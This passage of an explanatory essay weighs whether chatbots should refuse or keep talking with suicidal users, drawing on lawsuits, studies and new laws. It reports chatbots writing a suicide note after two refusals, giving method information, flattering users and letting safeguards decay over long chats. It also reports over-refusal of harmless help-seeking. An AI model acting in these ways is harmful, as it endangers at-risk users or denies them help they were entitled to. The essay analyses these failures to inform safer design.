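Switching also has a fair chance of succeeding. In the survey by Li and colleagues, some models refused far fewer of the same prompts than others did. A user can also download an open model with its safety training removed. That takes more effort than opening a rival's app, so the people who do it are likely to be the most determined. Even a very small number of them could account for much of the harm, like the 10% in the invented example who reached the worst forum.

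None of this gives a value for *d*. The main studies of chatbot refusals coded the text, collected ratings or interviewed users, but did not follow people to their next source. Any claim that refusals mostly stop people, or mostly drive them to something worse, is therefore a guess.

The share would be much easier to measure than health outcomes. A company could already count how many refused users send a similar request within a day, and how many of them get an answer the second time. To see who goes elsewhere, it would need volunteers who agree to share their browsing or answer a short question the next day. If it randomly gave them either a bare decline or a refusal with a reason and an alternative, about 290 people in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *d* from 30% to 20%. It would also have to record what the second source told them, because *d* includes both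 moves to a pharmacist's website and moves to a forum that encourages self-harm.

It is fairest to compare everyone who received one kind of reply with everyone who received the other. Comparing only the people who left with those who stayed would not show how harmful the second source was, because the people who left may already have been in more danger.

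## When is it safer for a chatbot to refuse than to keep talking?

A refusal can send someone to a worse source of help, but sometimes the chatbot does more harm than the alternatives. Several families say this was true for relatives who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. A chatbot has good reason to withhold suicide methods from anyone at risk, however long they have been talking. It is harder to say whether it should also end the conversation and hand the person over to someone else, because the evidence is mostly individual cases and tests of what models write.

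### Two deaths and their possible causes

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also say OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

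In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to cite a change in OpenAI's rules on refusing. The company's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to decline requests for self-harm content. Its May 2024 rules required the chatbot to stay in the conversation when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, let them feel heard and encourage them to seek support. The parents argue that this change weakened their son's protection. The later rule is closer to what crisis counsellors do, so the dispute is partly about whether a chatbot can follow it safely.

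OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said that Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what the chats contain, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous information in between. The number of referrals is therefore a poor guide to whether a conversation was safe.

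Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (MPR News, 2026), which carries NPR's story, reports that Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it called her brave and suggested steps that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and contacting the 988 crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked.

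Rottenberg had people to talk to. She was living with her parents, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. She was also seeing a therapist, who did not know she was suicidal. Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, "and she might be alive today". But Reiley also says her daughter was deeply ashamed of struggling, and shame could have kept her silent anyway.

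| | Adam Raine | Sophie Rottenberg |
|---|---|---|
| What the family alleges or believes | ChatGPT supplied information about methods and deepened his despair | ChatGPT kept her from confiding in people |
| What the record shows | He talked to ChatGPT about suicide, and OpenAI says it often urged him to seek help | ChatGPT recommended 988, and granted a request it had twice refused |
| What nobody knows | Whether he would have lived without ChatGPT | Whether she contacted 988, and whether she would otherwise have told anyone |

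Cases like these can't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million of its 900 million users. Roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide annually even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it shortly beforehand. Courts and journalists also hear far more about people who died than about people who got through a bad night after talking to a chatbot.

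The cases do show specific failures, though, such as a chatbot that refuses twice and then complies on the third request. A company can fix these failures before it knows what caused a death.

### Where the lawsuits stand

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the Raine case coordinated with similar suits. There were 13 cases according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), but 12 according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

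No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the families' lawyers expected the number of suits to reach at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. In August, the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the lawyers who would lead the families' side.

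OpenAI and the families suing it disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, so that standard would not apply. In either case, the families have to prove causation, and the evidence is weakest on that point.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy disclosed suicidal thoughts. If a court treated that inaction as a defect, companies might conclude that the safest policy is to cut off anyone who mentions suicide, which would reduce their legal risk but might not make users safer.

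Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit from Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. Because the main accusation concerns what the company told the public, a ruling on it may not settle what caused any particular death.

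### Why a long conversation might become dangerous

In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. It said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against those safeguards. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After hundreds of messages in which it has acted as a loyal confidant, that history may influence the next reply more than its safety training does.

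A long conversation would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because it gives them more chances to fail. Suppose one reply in 500 to a suicidal user is dangerous. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply is then 2% after ten replies and 63% after 500. This assumes failures are independent, but one bad reply may make the next more likely. Most tests of chatbots use much shorter conversations, so a model can do well on them and still be unsafe for its heaviest users.

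A chatbot may also make things worse by agreeing with the user. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that chatbots flatter and please because companies want to keep people engaged. Training could also cause this unintentionally, since people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Such agreement is harmless in a conversation about a holiday, but it can endanger someone who is convinced that their family would be better off without them.

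A chatbot can accept that someone is in pain without accepting their conclusion, as counsellors do. Reiley said a good therapist would have asked her daughter what she had done to deserve such a harsh judgment of herself. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said ChatGPT answered Rottenberg's requests without necessarily responding to her state of mind. It also never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist, a question current chatbots still rarely ask when someone declines help.

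The third proposed mechanism is that confiding in a chatbot replaces confiding in other people. Someone who has described the worst part of their day to a chatbot may feel relieved enough not to tell anyone else. Reiley thinks this happened, and it is plausible because a chatbot is always available and people don't worry about burdening it. But lonely people are also more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a link between heavy use and isolation wouldn't show which came first.

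Refusing to continue a conversation stops the chatbot's safeguards from weakening further, at least until the person starts a new one, but it doesn't correct a despairing belief that the chatbot has already endorsed. It restores human contact only if the person then turns to a human. The case for stopping is therefore strongest when the chatbot has begun to make dangerous mistakes and someone else is available to take over.

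### What models have answered and what they have withheld

On the day the Raines sued, McBain and colleagues published a study testing whether chatbots withhold direct answers when they should. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, they asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, for 9,000 replies in all. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be for a chatbot to answer each question, and the researchers recorded whether each reply answered directly.

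None of the chatbots directly answered any of the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude answered all the very-low-risk ones. But ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Some of its direct answers compared how lethal different methods were. Yet it tended not to answer harmless requests for help, such as a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Gemini was less likely to answer questions about suicide at any risk level.

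A rule that made ChatGPT refuse more often would have corrected the first mistake but worsened the second, because ChatGPT would have refused someone looking for support just when they were willing to accept it.

The percentages are rough because the 9,000 replies came from only 30 questions. If the questions were spread evenly over five levels of risk, each level had only six, and a different result on one question would change that level's rate by 17 points. An indirect reply could also be good if it withheld a dangerous fact and asked whether the person was safe. The researchers queried the models in October 2024 through the companies' services for software developers, which may lack some of the protections in the consumer apps.

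In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of people with mental health conditions and asked questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with the person. The models expressed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards people with depression. This matters for moralizing refusals because someone who asks about drinking may get a colder reply than someone who says they are sad, though a model's survey answers may differ from its replies to patients.

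The researchers also wrote messages containing signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions and other symptoms, and compared the models' replies with those of human therapists. The therapists responded appropriately about 93% of the time and the models no more than about 80%. In one case, GPT-4o answered a thinly veiled suicidal message as an ordinary factual question. More refusals might not have prevented this, because a chatbot has to recognize danger before it can refuse on those grounds.

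Both studies cover models that companies have since replaced. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison. The researchers collected 2,046 messages suggesting a crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violent thoughts and drug withdrawal, and had five models reply to each three times. Another language model, which the researchers had checked against human experts, scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

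GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model very rarely gave harmful replies. GPT-4o mini (the model behind ChatGPT in McBain's study), a Llama model and a Grok model gave them much more often. OpenAI's small models seem to have improved a lot in a year or so. But all five models handled indirect signs of danger poorly and relied on formulaic replies that often did not fit the user's situation. Transluce and Scale AI found that newer models had similar trouble with less obvious crises.

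Chatbots now have less reason to refuse when someone plainly says they are suicidal, because good models seldom say anything dangerous in reply to one such message. The remaining danger is in long conversations and disguised requests, where a chatbot may not detect that it should stop.

### The case for staying

People often turn to a chatbot because they feel they have nobody else. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used one during a mental health crisis. Each person described their most memorable experience, including why they chose a chatbot, what they hoped for and what they did next. Many said they could not get professional help or were afraid of burdening the people around them.

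The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered contact with other people essential in a crisis. This seems to conflict with the finding that users went to a chatbot partly to avoid people. Ajmani and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the conversation as a sign that the person is already willing to do something about their distress. They want the chatbot to be a bridge to other people, and say a responsible reply should make the person readier to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one.

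They base this on the stages-of-change model, in which people go from not considering a change to considering it, preparing for it, and then acting. By this account, a chatbot can help someone who isn't ready to call a crisis line tonight. If a man says he could never tell his sister how bad things are, the chatbot could ask what he fears she would say, then help him write a first sentence to send her. He may not send it until tomorrow, but he would have made progress that he wouldn't have made if the chatbot had only given him a phone number.

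The study has clear limits. It recruited participants through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, so they may have been more open to seeking help than most people. All were over 18, and about 40% were 25 or younger. Its survey could not include people whose conversations ended in the worst outcomes. The findings are good evidence of why people choose chatbots in a crisis, but nobody has tested the proposed bridge against a refusal.

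If a chatbot gave 1,000 people a list of crisis services and then ended the conversation, about 160 would try one, at the rate found in the Koko trial, and 840 would have neither a counsellor nor the chatbot. Nobody has measured whether more or fewer people would try a service if the chatbot kept talking. Talking might make people less inclined to seek human help, as Reiley believes it did for her daughter. If only 10% then tried a service, that would be 60 fewer people than after a refusal. But if talking prepared people to seek help and 25% tried a service, 90 more would do so.

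Whether refusing is safer probably depends on whether the person has other people to turn to. Rottenberg had a therapist and attentive parents, so anything that moved her towards them could have helped a great deal. Some of Ajmani's participants had no such people nearby, and ending the conversation might have left them completely alone.

### Handing over without hanging up

A chatbot can refuse a request without ending the conversation, and some developers now treat these as separate decisions. In 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but told them not to use that ability if someone might be at imminent risk of hurting themselves or others. Anthropic's constitution also instructs Claude to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if it can't say more.

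OpenAI went further towards active referral in May 2026, when it introduced Trusted Contact. This feature lets ChatGPT users name someone the company can alert in a crisis, if that person agrees. When the system detects talk of suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message to tell them that self-harm came up and ask them to check in. The message contains no details of the chat.

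Unlike a printed phone number, this doesn't leave everything to the distressed person. It also involves a human before anyone raises an alarm, so it should produce fewer false alarms than an automatic system. But the person must have set it up beforehand. Rottenberg was hiding her thoughts from everyone she knew, and someone in her position seems unlikely to name a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a user can also switch to another account, and could become more distressed if the chosen contact turns them down. OpenAI says adoption has been good but gave NPR no figures.

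Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation. A human could then take over without the chatbot having to keep talking or send the user away. But more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a company could not provide this for everyone without a very large staff. It would have to reserve human help for those in most danger, and chatbots are poor at recognizing people who only hint at the danger they are in.

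### How safe completion rewards a useful answer

Older safety training taught a model to answer a request fully if it was allowed and decline it otherwise. That decision depended heavily on wording, so the model declined innocent people who phrased a question badly and could fully answer someone with harmful intentions who phrased it well. The safe-completion method of Yuan and colleagues evaluates the reply instead of the request.

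During training, the model produces replies and receives two scores for each, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Multiplying them gives the reward. A reply can earn a helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's interests in another way, for example with a safe alternative. These invented scores show how the multiplication works:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
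|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare decline | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe general information and a useful next step | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of zero. But among safe replies, the most helpful one scores highest, so the model learns to offer what help it can.

Yuan and colleagues compared models trained this way with models trained to refuse. The new method made replies considerably more helpful and also safer, especially when a question's answer could have both harmless and harmful uses. When the models did make mistakes, those mistakes tended to be less severe.

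These results all come from grading text, so they do not show that fewer people came to harm. The method also suits some dangers better than others. With a question about chemicals, the danger lies mainly in how much detail the model gives, so a less detailed answer solves the problem. With a suicidal user, every reply might be free of dangerous detail while the whole conversation keeps the person up until four in the morning and away from everyone else. A reward based on single replies would not account for that. If graders consider longer replies more helpful, it might even discourage a model from briefly saying that it is time to call someone.

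### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to operate a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Companies must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and some others, but it could well cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

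The company must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law, which took effect two months earlier, in November 2025, also requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services. The chatbots must also remind all users, not only minors, at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. The ban gives companies a reason to have their chatbots decline anything that resembles therapy, but it doesn't require a referral.

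These laws probably encourage standard referrals, because a regulator can easily check whether a chatbot showed a crisis number but not whether it asked the right question. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A chatbot that repeats a crisis number ten times to someone who has declined it would add more to that total than one that asks what is stopping them from calling. The Raine case shows how little we can learn from such a total, since OpenAI claims its chatbot prompted Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

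The wording could also discourage conversation. "Content" about suicide could mean only encouragement or methods, or it could include a chatbot asking someone whether they are thinking of killing themselves. A cautious lawyer would choose the broader reading and recommend that the chatbot give a phone number and then stop talking. Companies must also report their protocols for prohibiting replies about suicidal thoughts or actions, which supports the broader reading.

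Lawmakers still have good reasons to require at least a referral. The largest companies' chatbots already refer almost everyone who plainly discloses suicidal thoughts, but a small companion app might not, and its users may be lonelier than most. A referral is easy to provide and helps some of those who see it. Lawmakers also can't specify a good conversation while researchers disagree about what one is, and the lawsuits may take years to produce any standard.

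A better minimum standard would state that a chatbot may ask about suicide and keep talking after it makes a referral. It could also require companies to report how many people reached a crisis service, instead of how many times the chatbot displayed a crisis line number. Companies would then have a reason to find out which replies lead people to get help.
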